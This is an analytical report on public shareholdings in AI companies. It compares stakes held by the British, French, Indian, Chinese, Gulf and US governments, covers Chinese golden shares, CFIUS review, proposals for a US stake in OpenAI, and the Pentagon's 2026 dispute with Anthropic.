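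But Ineffable hardly depends on public computers. At the fund's own price of £4.70 an hour, Ineffable's seed round could pay for about 175 million GPU hours, while the state offers at most one million. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Google is also a shareholder, so Ineffable has much more to lose by upsetting Google than by upsetting the British government.

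Contracts do not yet give the government influence over Ineffable either, because the company has nothing to sell. They matter more to a company like Cosine, which sells to defence contractors and other organisations that want AI on their own premises. Its co-founder Yang Li said at the launch that the public computing time would let Cosine train its model on British infrastructure for the first time. A government that supplies computing time and may also buy the product can influence what such a company builds, even if it owns no shares.

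That leaves contacts and goodwill. Ineffable's main asset is a small group of researchers, so quick visas may be worth more to it than free computing. Its managers would also take a call from a minister, but they would probably do so even if the government owned no shares, because Britain makes the laws they work under.

One of those laws, the National Security and Investment Act, gives the government something much closer to a veto. It lets ministers block a purchase that threatens national security, and AI is among the sectors it covers most strictly. If a foreign company tried to buy Ineffable, Britain could use the act whether the state owned 0.4 per cent of the company or none of it. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that the unit administering the act now belongs to the business ministry, where the AI minister also has a role. The AI minister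 therefore promotes the fund's companies while working in the ministry that reviews their sale.

The stake, though small, shows private investors and recruits that Britain wants the company to succeed, and it would bring in money if Ineffable did well. If the company were one day worth $500 billion and the bank had avoided further dilution, its 0.4 per cent would be worth $2 billion, a hundredfold return for the public. The stake would still carry too few votes to influence how the company handled a dangerous model.

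### The growth fund starts investing in defence

No intelligence or defence body has announced that it took part in the Ineffable deal. But Britain's growth funds and security funds are becoming less clearly separate. In November 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund made its first joint investment with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, buying shares in Agon, a start-up that builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI.

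Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million. If that valuation is post-money, the Sovereign AI Fund's usual maximum investment would have bought about 3 per cent of the company, more than ten times the share it would buy in Ineffable. The same sum would have bought less than 0.2 per cent of the chip designer Fractile, which the fund backed in the same month and which was worth more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

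The British Business Bank, Ineffable's other public shareholder, already helps to run the national security fund. This does not mean that security officials see Ineffable's papers, but outsiders can no longer tell from the investor's name whether a British stake is civilian. It would help if the government said which public bodies may receive each company's confidential information.

### In-Q-Tel's AI companies

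In-Q-Tel is clearly connected to intelligence, but most of the AI companies it has invested in are specialists. Databricks, which has announced an investment from In-Q-Tel, sells software for storing and analysing data and building AI applications with it. It has trained its own language models, including one in 2024 that competed with the best freely available models, but its customers now also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its platform. Deepgram, another announced holding, makes software that turns speech into text and text into speech, which an intelligence agency could use to transcribe thousands of hours of recordings.

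In-Q-Tel's reported 2026 investment in Odyssey comes closest to frontier AI. Odyssey builds world models, which are AI systems that learn to simulate how surroundings look and change. They could help train robots or rehearse military operations. World models are an active area of research, but Odyssey does not compete with the leading developers of general-purpose AI.

Odyssey was also one of the first six companies to receive British public computing time. The company combines its founders' British research team with an operation in California, so both governments can plausibly regard it as a national asset. If the reports are right, an American intelligence investor may profit from a model that British taxpayers helped pay to train, and may see company information that the British government does not. Britain could try to prevent this through its computing agreements, but it has not published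 them.

In-Q-Tel does not appear to have announced a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could hold an undisclosed stake, but this would give it hardly any influence, and US agencies can already get these companies' models by contract.

### France and Mistral, India and Sarvam

France holds a stake in Mistral, an AI company founded in Paris in 2023, through the public investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral already sells general-purpose AI. It trains large language models and has released many of them for anyone to download. Bpifrance joined the company's first funding round and has invested again since. The French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public institution that manages savings and pensions, jointly own the bank.

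Bpifrance does not appear to have published the size of its stake in Mistral. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and received about 11 per cent of the company and an advisory seat on its strategic committee. Since that investment gave ASML only an advisory role, a public bank with a much smaller holding is unlikely to control what Mistral builds or whom it serves.

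In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced an agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement. Mistral has also worked since 2025 with Helsing, a German defence company, on AI for military systems.

The public stake in Mistral did not necessarily lead to its military work. Bpifrance, which holds the shares, belongs to a different part of the state from the armed forces, and the army had a strong reason to choose Mistral anyway because no other French company offers comparable models. The contract lets the ministry adapt the models and decide where they run, which the shares would not, so France could sell its whole stake and keep its military access.

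Under India's reported arrangement, the government would instead receive shares in exchange for computing time. In April 2025 the electronics and IT ministry's AI programme chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model for Indian languages. It promised the company 4,096 advanced Nvidia GPUs for six months. Running them continuously would use about 18 million GPU hours, 18 times the maximum available to a British start-up.

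Exchanging computing time for shares can give a government a much larger stake than Britain has in Ineffable. If a British start-up were worth £30 million after such a deal, a million GPU hours at £4.70 each would buy nearly 16 per cent of it. Britain gives such companies the computing time and keeps only a right to invest later, whereas India would own shares from the start. India's method gives taxpayers a better claim on any success, but it requires founders to give up more of their company, and those who can raise private money may refuse.

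Sarvam is well behind the leading American and Chinese developers. It needs public computers far more than Ineffable does, which gives the Indian government more influence over it, with or without the shares. The developers nearest the frontier can most easily pay for their own computing, so a democracy that wants influence over them would have to offer something they cannot buy elsewhere or spend far more than any of these funds has spent.

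## How do China and the Gulf states use their stakes in AI companies?

Chinese state investment funds put large sums into AI developers and appear to get little control. The state also holds golden shares in internet companies, which cost almost nothing but come with a board seat and, in the best-documented case, power over content. Gulf wealth funds own shares in the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without any announced control rights, although the chairman of one fund is also his country's national security adviser.

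### China's guidance funds

A government guidance fund is a pool of public money that a ministry, province or city invests in industries it wants to promote. It can buy shares in companies or put money into other funds that do. These funds matter more now that foreign investors have pulled back. Deals with foreign investors made up 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 but about 20 per cent in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

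Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported that China had registered a national AI fund of 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). That is about twelve times the £500 million with which Britain launched its Sovereign AI Fund. According to Ma and Tan's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (2025), the industry and finance ministries set up the fund together. A state-backed firm manages it, and it invests mainly in young companies (South China Morning Post, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, 2025).

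Almost all of the AI fund's money came from another state fund, which China created to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. Zhang (2025) reports that this chip fund supplied 60 billion yuan, and that the chip fund's own 344 billion yuan came from 19 state shareholders, including the finance ministry and six large state-owned banks. The AI fund is therefore partly an extension of China's chip policy, and a developer that runs its models on Chinese chips serves the purposes of both funds.

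In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves China's cabinet, issued instructions for correcting well-known faults in guidance funds. Local governments had used the funds to lure companies from neighbouring areas, some managers were incompetent or too cautious, and officials interfered in individual investments. According to a 2026 essay in The Wire China, corruption and waste plagued the earlier chip funds, but critics overlook a recent change in how China manages innovation.

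### State money in Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Zhipu, founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, received money from state investors in five cities within about four months. According to Caixin Global (2025), it raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors including two state companies in Hangzhou, and investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu also took part. Beijing's AI fund added 200 million yuan in April. In July, Zhipu announced another 1 billion yuan from two Shanghai investors.

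The cities probably wanted more than a financial return, since many guidance funds have to invest locally or face pressure to do so. The Edge Singapore reports that Zhipu's backers, who include local governments and large technology companies, helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. Zhipu might have won some of these contracts anyway, because state-owned enterprises prefer custom-built AI systems to public cloud services, and Zhipu builds such systems. The United States has restricted exports to Zhipu, which mainly serves Chinese institutions.

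In January 2026 Zhipu raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($558 million) by listing in Hong Kong. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, named Beijing's state capital among the 11 cornerstone investors, who promise to buy shares before a public sale begins. Government bodies own 4.9 per cent of the listed company and Tsinghua another 3.5 per cent, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of ownership in five Chinese AI developers by the data company WireScreen.

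The state's interest in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, is larger but harder to see. None of the 13 direct shareholders in its Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen traced each shareholder's owners and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 per cent. For example, a Shenzhen investment fund holds 11.76 per cent of the company, and China's national pension fund supplied 29.37 per cent of that fund's money, according to 华夏时报's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股* (2026). That gives the pension fund an indirect stake of 3.5 per cent. WireScreen puts the pension fund's total stake at 7.4 per cent, so the rest must come through other funds.

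The 18.1 per cent is the state's share of any profits, not of the votes. Investors in a fund normally leave voting to its manager, and Moonshot's founder holds 51.8 per cent of the Beijing company. Chinese records do not cover the parent companies that many Chinese start-ups register abroad, so the state's share of the whole Moonshot group could be different.

State investors can offer Moonshot more than money. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that funds from Beijing and Shanghai became shareholders, as did China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company. Wang Peng, a researcher Cheng interviewed, thinks China Mobile could add Kimi, Moonshot's AI model, to its phone services and give the startup steadier access to computing power. This is a forecast, though, and China Mobile could agree to do both without owning shares.

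DeepSeek is the most revealing case because the state received such a small stake. In May 2026 Cheng cited media reports that the state chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported that when DeepSeek registered its new shareholders in July, the national AI fund held only 0.28 per cent of the company. The newspaper estimated DeepSeek's post-money valuation at 320 to 350 billion yuan, which would put the cost of the stake at 0.9 to 1 billion yuan, less than 2 per cent of the AI fund's money.

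On the reported terms, the state fund's stake in DeepSeek is the only outside stake with a vote. The commercial investors accepted non-voting shares in a partnership and agreed not to sell for five years. The fund's 0.28 per cent vote cannot outvote Liang Wenfeng, the founder, who had an 81.6 per cent interest in August. But Chinese company law lets direct shareholders in a company of this type inspect its accounts and board resolutions, so the fund probably has more access to information about DeepSeek than investors who put in much more money.

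DeepSeek's second round brought in larger state-owned companies. They invested through a new partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile supplied 7.65 per cent of the partnership's money, giving it an indirect stake of 1.3 per cent in DeepSeek. If the round raised the reported 105.5 billion yuan, China Mobile paid about 8 billion. An arm of the state-linked broker Citic Securities has a stake of the same size, and China Telecom has about 0.5 per cent.

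These investors had little bargaining power with DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that manages the partnership through which they invested. A person familiar with the deal told the reporter that DeepSeek screened investors, gave them few documents and left almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

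| Developer | State interest | How the state holds it | Who has most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 4.9 per cent, plus Tsinghua's 3.5 per cent | Holdings in the listing prospectus | Eight allied shareholders with 30.2 per cent |
| Moonshot | 18.1 per cent of the Beijing company | Through funds and partnerships | The founder |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 per cent after the first round, then about 3 per cent more through three state-linked companies | The first stake directly, the others through a partnership | The founder |

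The Chinese state can influence these companies through laws, licences, chips and contracts, but the three cases do not support the idea that state money automatically brings state control.

### Do private investors follow the Chinese state?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a much broader view of Chinese state funds, covering 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. The researchers combined two commercial databases with China's company registry. Three of the four also wrote the earlier study of Chinese police contracts.

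The researchers' main difficulty was tracing the money, because 73 per cent of it passed through other funds. They followed it through as many as four layers of ownership and linked more than 90 per cent to companies that make goods or provide services. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. The researchers identified these companies by terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation" in their registered descriptions, so most of them have little in common with a frontier AI developer.

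Of these companies, 4,115 had both government and private venture investors, and the government invested first in about 71 per cent of them. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when public money reached it through another fund. The difference was greatest among companies that had produced little software, which gave private investors less to judge them by. Beraja and colleagues suggest that investors treat a direct government investment as a sign that a company is promising or fits future policy.

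Government funds also seem to choose weaker companies that then grow quickly. At the time of investment, companies with private backers had produced about three times as much software as those with government backers. Afterwards, the government-backed companies increased their output by around 500 per cent, a faster rate than the privately backed ones, which still remained ahead in total output. The same increase in output is a larger percentage for a company that starts with less. A company that goes from 2 programs to 12 has grown by 500 per cent, while one that goes from 6 to 24 has grown by 300 per cent and still produced twice as much.

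The order of investment does not prove that state money caused private money to follow. Government funds may invest earlier, or private investors may want the political connections that come with a state shareholder. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that corruption could play a part and nobody yet knows whether the results justify the cost. They also warn against applying their findings to countries where private investors can more easily learn about companies and policy.

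A state endorsement would matter even less to a developer like DeepSeek, which had more willing investors than it could accept. In the second round, the state companies invested alongside Tencent and other private investors, several of whom had already invested in the first. The study is better evidence about unknown software companies in poor provinces, where a city fund may be the first investor to notice them.

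### What a golden share gives Beijing

Chinese golden shares are usually 1 per cent stakes in a technology company's local unit. Officials call them special management shares, and the unit's charter sets out the rights they carry. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times (2023).

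The ByteDance case is unusually well documented because reporters saw the charter. In April 2021, three state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1 per cent of the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. That price values the whole unit at only 200 million yuan, or about $30 million, which is hard to explain as a market price. The state groups were evidently buying the rights that came with the shares.

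Chinese state investors in a ByteDance unit could nominate one of its three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official from the internet regulator. Wu could vote on business strategy, mergers, profits and the appointment and pay of the three top managers. The other two directors could outvote him on some issues, but nobody could appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who oversees censorship, without his approval. He could also call board meetings and either chair a content safety committee or choose its chair. These powers covered Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao.

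ByteDance replied that the unit had no ownership of its global operations and no view into them or influence over them. The company has an obvious reason to tell foreign governments this, and the charter does not settle whether it is true, since Wu could have informal influence elsewhere. But the documents show control over content inside China, not over TikTok abroad.

Less is known about the state's stakes in Alibaba. Sawt Beirut reports that in September 2022 Zhejiang Media Group, a state-owned company, took 1 per cent of a unit of Alibaba's video service Youku. In January 2023, an entity under the internet regulator's investment fund took 1 per cent of another Alibaba unit, which then appointed a director with the same name as one of the regulator's officials. Two people involved told reporters that the purpose was to tighten control over content on Youku and Alibaba's web browser. The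 exact rights in the unit's charter are not public and may differ from those at ByteDance.

The law professor Angela Zhang concludes that golden shares give the government a director, vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say in the business. She bases this on the ByteDance case and a similar stake in Sina, which runs the social network Weibo (Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*). The analyst Banny Lam told The Standard that state stakes could also benefit Alibaba and Tencent by helping them get approval for new businesses and lowering the risk of another crackdown (*Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*).

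ByteDance and Alibaba also build advanced AI models, but the known golden-share rights concern media content. No published charter lets a state director approve a model, inspect its weights or choose its training data. Beijing has other means of controlling models. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules and undergo security assessments. A golden share could still give officials an early view of a product from inside the boardroom, which the rules do not.

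### Gulf money in American developers

The Gulf funds have invested in developers that their governments do not regulate. Abu Dhabi set up the investment company MGX in 2024, with its wealth fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. According to the developers' announcements and press reports, MGX and Qatar's wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, both invested again in the same companies as valuations rose.

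| Date | Developer | Gulf investor | Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | A company tied to Mubadala | About $500 million of existing shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | MGX | Part of a $6.6 billion round |
| December 2024 | xAI | MGX and Qatar's fund | Part of a $6 billion round |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Qatar's fund | Part of a $13 billion round |
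| October 2025 | OpenAI | MGX | Part of a $6.6 billion sale of existing shares |
| January 2026 | xAI | MGX and Qatar's fund | Part of a $20 billion round |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MGX and Qatar's fund | Part of a $30 billion round, with MGX among the co-leaders |

Except for the FTX purchase, the amounts are for whole transactions, and the developers did not say how much each Gulf fund contributed. The stakes are probably small. At Anthropic's February 2026 post-money valuation of $380 billion, even $2 billion would have bought only about 0.5 per cent. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX that month, so it is harder to work out how much of the AI business xAI's former investors own.

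MGX raises an intelligence question because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, a company that builds AI. If MGX received a developer's technical plans, the same person would be responsible for keeping them confidential, for his country's security and for G42. Even with a standard confidentiality clause, the developer would have little way to check whether he used the plans in his other work.

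No public evidence shows that MGX has passed information from an American AI developer to Emirati intelligence. The concern arises because Tahnoon is both MGX's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser. It does not apply in the same way to the Qatari fund, which is also controlled by a foreign state but is not chaired by a national security adviser.

The Emirates also want American chips. In May 2025 they agreed with the United States to build a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 as the builder and OpenAI among the first partners. They also promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, so investment in the United States was openly part of a bargain over chips. This doesn't prove that MGX bought its OpenAI shares to get chips, because the promise concerned data centres rather than shares in developers, but the shares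 may have helped build the relationship.

### Amodei's memo on taking the money

In July 2025 Wired published a message that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had sent to staff about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected that taking the money would enrich dictators, and called this a real drawback. But he wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

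He argued mainly that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He had hoped that the leading developers would all refuse the money, but rivals were already taking it. Anthropic would therefore seek a purely financial investment that gave the Gulf states no control.

Amodei also set out the case against his own decision. Even without a vote, an investor who might contribute to the next round can gain what he called soft power, because the company does not want to disappoint it. He also expected to be accused of hypocrisy, since he had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. He opposed large data centres in the Gulf, which he considered more dangerous than accepting investment because they would put the hardware that runs powerful AI within an authoritarian government's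 reach.

His distinction between shares and data centres is sound, because a government that hosts a company's computers might seize them, while one that owns 0.5 per cent of the company cannot. The argument about competition is weaker, because every developer can point to a rival that has already taken the money, which leaves none of them a reason to stop. A purely financial stake does not solve the problem of soft power either. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's next round within two months of the memo and invested again five months later, when MGX also took part. Repeated investment like this would make a company wary of upsetting an investor, though no one has shown that Anthropic changed a decision to please either fund.

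### When is a foreign stake passive?

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US, looks at what an investor can see and do. It can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since Congress expanded its powers in 2018, it can also review some non-controlling stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A leading AI developer probably falls into at least one of these categories.

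A stake without control counts as a covered investment only if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in decisions beyond ordinary voting. There is no minimum size, so a fund with a 0.1 per cent stake and a board observer can face review. A 5 per cent stake with only ordinary votes may fall outside this part of the rules.

Technical information means, roughly, nonpublic knowledge that someone would need to design, develop or test a critical technology. It could include a developer's unpublished method for training a model, if the method relates to a technology that the rules cover, but it does not include financial information such as quarterly revenue. A Gulf fund could therefore receive a developer's accounts and remain a passive investor, but it could lose that status if engineers briefed it on how the next model works.

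CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, such as keeping an investor away from technical data, and the president can block a purchase or order a sale. Investors do not have to report most small stakes in advance, but the committee can examine them after the deal closes. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that US officials had made a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its minority stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by Sam Altman.

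The FTX shares look like a passive investment, because they reportedly carried no votes and the buyer got them from a bankrupt shareholder rather than negotiating with Anthropic. MGX's role as a co-leader in 2026 is less clear. Investors who lead a round usually have more say over its terms, and MGX may have asked for information that a smaller investor would not get. Neither MGX nor Qatar's fund has an announced board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither had one at xAI before SpaceX took it over. No public information shows whether either fund has an observer or receives technical briefings. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of a public statement does not mean that it reviewed and approved these deals.

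MGX does take board seats at other companies. When investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, MGX received a 15 per cent stake and one of its executives became a director. The contrast suggests that MGX's passive role at the AI developers was negotiated rather than a general preference.

### Control, industrial policy and influence

A regulator gained a say over Douyin's editor-in-chief through a 1 per cent stake. Government bodies own 18.1 per cent of Moonshot, but that stake gives them no known veto.

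| Use of shares | Best example | Documented | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator's tool | ByteDance's Chinese unit | A director with power over the editor-in-chief and content committee | Influence over TikTok abroad or over AI models |
| Industrial policy | Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek | State funding, and reported help in winning customers | Direction of research, or access to models through the shares |
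| A route to chips and influence | MGX in OpenAI and Anthropic | Repeated investment, and a separate agreement that links investment to chips | Technical information reaching Emirati security officials, or pressure on company decisions |

The suspicions about China are more plausible than those about the Emirates. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with officials, so the state could gain access to a Chinese developer's models without relying on its shares in the company. The absence of special shareholder rights therefore does little to rule out such access. The Emirates have no such legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would need a contractual right, a willing employee, or a company worried about securing its next investment.

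The Emirates' data centres depend on American chips, and the US government can refuse export licences if it concludes that an Emirati investor has misused a developer's secrets. MGX therefore has a strong reason to respect the limits on its stakes for as long as the Emirates need those chips.

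## What stakes has the United States proposed to take in its leading AI companies?

The Trump administration has discussed taking about 5 per cent of OpenAI, and perhaps of its main rivals, but it appears to have made no deal by early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half. The government already has a lot of power over these companies without owning any of them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed this year.

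### The stakes Washington already holds

The government's recent shareholdings differ widely in their terms. The largest by value is its 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, which CSIS puts at $8.9 billion. The government got this stake for money that Congress had meant to give away as grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. It has little formal say in the company, so its interest is mainly financial.

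The Defense Department holds 15 per cent of MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Nearly every defence system uses rare earths, and China does more than 90 per cent of the world's refining. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it some control but no money, the opposite of its Intel stake.

The newest stakes are in quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to tackle certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies, including IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares. GlobalFoundries planned to give the government a stake of about 1 per cent, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

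In all these deals the company received money or, in U.S. Steel's case, permission for a merger. The main proposal for AI developers would instead have them give their shares away.

### How the 5 per cent proposal came about

OpenAI seems to have raised the idea first. It approached the White House more than a year before the talks became public, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

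The news site NOTUS reported the talks on 4 June. The next day President Trump confirmed them to reporters aboard Air Force One, describing a plan in which "pieces could be given to the American public", who would become partners of the companies. In the version CNBC reported that day, OpenAI would donate shares to start a fund for this purpose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the stake under discussion is 1 to 5 per cent, with no taxpayer money involved.

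Earlier that week, Sanders had proposed a much larger government stake of 50 per cent in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly through a one-time tax that they would pay in stock. The disagreement did not follow party lines. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart", while David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected to a government stake.

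By late June Trump was arguing that a stake would make Americans rich, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested 5 per cent in early talks with officials, and that other AI developers might give the same. Sam Altman wanted to include his competitors, as Moon also described, probably because a company that gave away 5 per cent on its own would impose a cost on its investors that its rivals' investors escaped. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the government, according to press reports that month.

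### What 5 per cent would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, more than the $27 billion that Fortune counted for all of Washington's corporate stakes. Deutscher puts 5 per cent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion in July, which implies a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

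| Company and valuation | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 ($852 billion) | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| OpenAI, at the value it reportedly hopes to reach by listing ($1 trillion) | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic, July 2026 ($965 billion) | $48.25 billion | $482.5 billion |
| Anthropic, after its first day of trading ($1.75 trillion) | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |

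These sums are large for a government fund but small once divided among citizens. A 5 per cent stake in both OpenAI, at its March valuation, and Anthropic, at its value after its first day of trading, would be worth about $130 billion, or roughly $380 for each of about 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, as a cautious endowment might, would send each of them about $15 a year. Under Sanders's plan the payment would be about $150. Neither payment would make anyone rich unless the companies grew many times larger.

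The fund might also have to sell shares to pay anything at all. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before its listing.

Existing shareholders would bear the cost of a donation. To give the government 5 per cent, a company could issue 5 new shares for every 95 that already exist. An investor who owned 10 per cent would own 9.5 per cent afterwards and receive nothing in return. To give the government 50 per cent, the company would have to issue one new share for each existing one, which would cut the same investor's stake to 5 per cent.

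### Where the proposal stands

The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* still described the stake as potential on 13 July. Neither the government nor OpenAI has announced an agreement since, though talks could be continuing in private.

Two later events apparently did not settle the question of government stakes. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments that Reuters described in December concern internal safety teams and outside auditors, not shares. The government is also not known to have bought shares when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists possible nationalisation among the political risks to investors.

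Now that Anthropic is listed, a federal fund could buy its shares on the open market without the company's consent, but it would need a great deal of money. Anthropic's base offering, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion for only about 5 per cent of the company. The government would have had to buy nearly all of that offering to get the stake that Altman suggested giving away.

### Donated, bought or legislated

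*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share of OpenAI. Deutscher reports that the plan may need an act of Congress. How hard it would be to create such a mechanism depends on how the government gets the shares.

| | Donated stake | Bought stake | Legislated stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A gift from the company, and probably a law that lets a public fund hold it | Money from Congress, or an existing programme such as the CHIPS Act | A new tax law |
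| Votes | Whatever the company offers | Whatever the two sides negotiate, or ordinary votes if the fund buys on the market | Whatever Congress writes into the law |
| Who receives money at the start | Nobody | The company, or the shareholder who sells | Nobody, because the company pays the tax in shares |
| Who receives later gains | The public fund, and possibly households | The Treasury or a public fund | The public fund |

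A company's directors would need a good reason to donate $42.6 billion of their shareholders' wealth, even if a donation looks like the simplest option. OpenAI and Anthropic could defend such a gift more easily than Google or Meta because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Investors might also accept a donation if they expected friendlier treatment from the government in return. The donation would then be partly an exchange, and a rival that had given nothing would have reason to complain.

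The US government got shares in Intel without asking Congress for new money, by changing the terms of a grant it had already promised. That method would be hard to use on a leading AI developer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. It had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it will need more capital, but private investors have so far been eager to supply it.

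Sanders's tax could apply to every company above a certain size, whether or not the company agreed. The tax would need a majority in both houses of Congress, and the companies would probably argue in court that it takes private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

Even a large shareholding might bring fewer votes than its size suggests. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. An ordinary 5 per cent stake would therefore give the government little say, and even 50 per cent might not give it control. A law meant to give the public control would have to override the founders' special rights as well as transfer shares.

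### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the White House was discussing shares in AI companies, the Pentagon was trying to change how one developer, Anthropic, did business without owning shares in it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

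The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put that wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), shows that officials also worried about relying on a supplier with its own views on military operations. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and Anthropic had raised its concerns with Palantir. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

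On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take its software on the government's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky for the military and the second that the military needs it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that the law's power over the company depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides.

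Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered that it be removed within 180 days. The decision also restricts what defence contractors may use for Pentagon work. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

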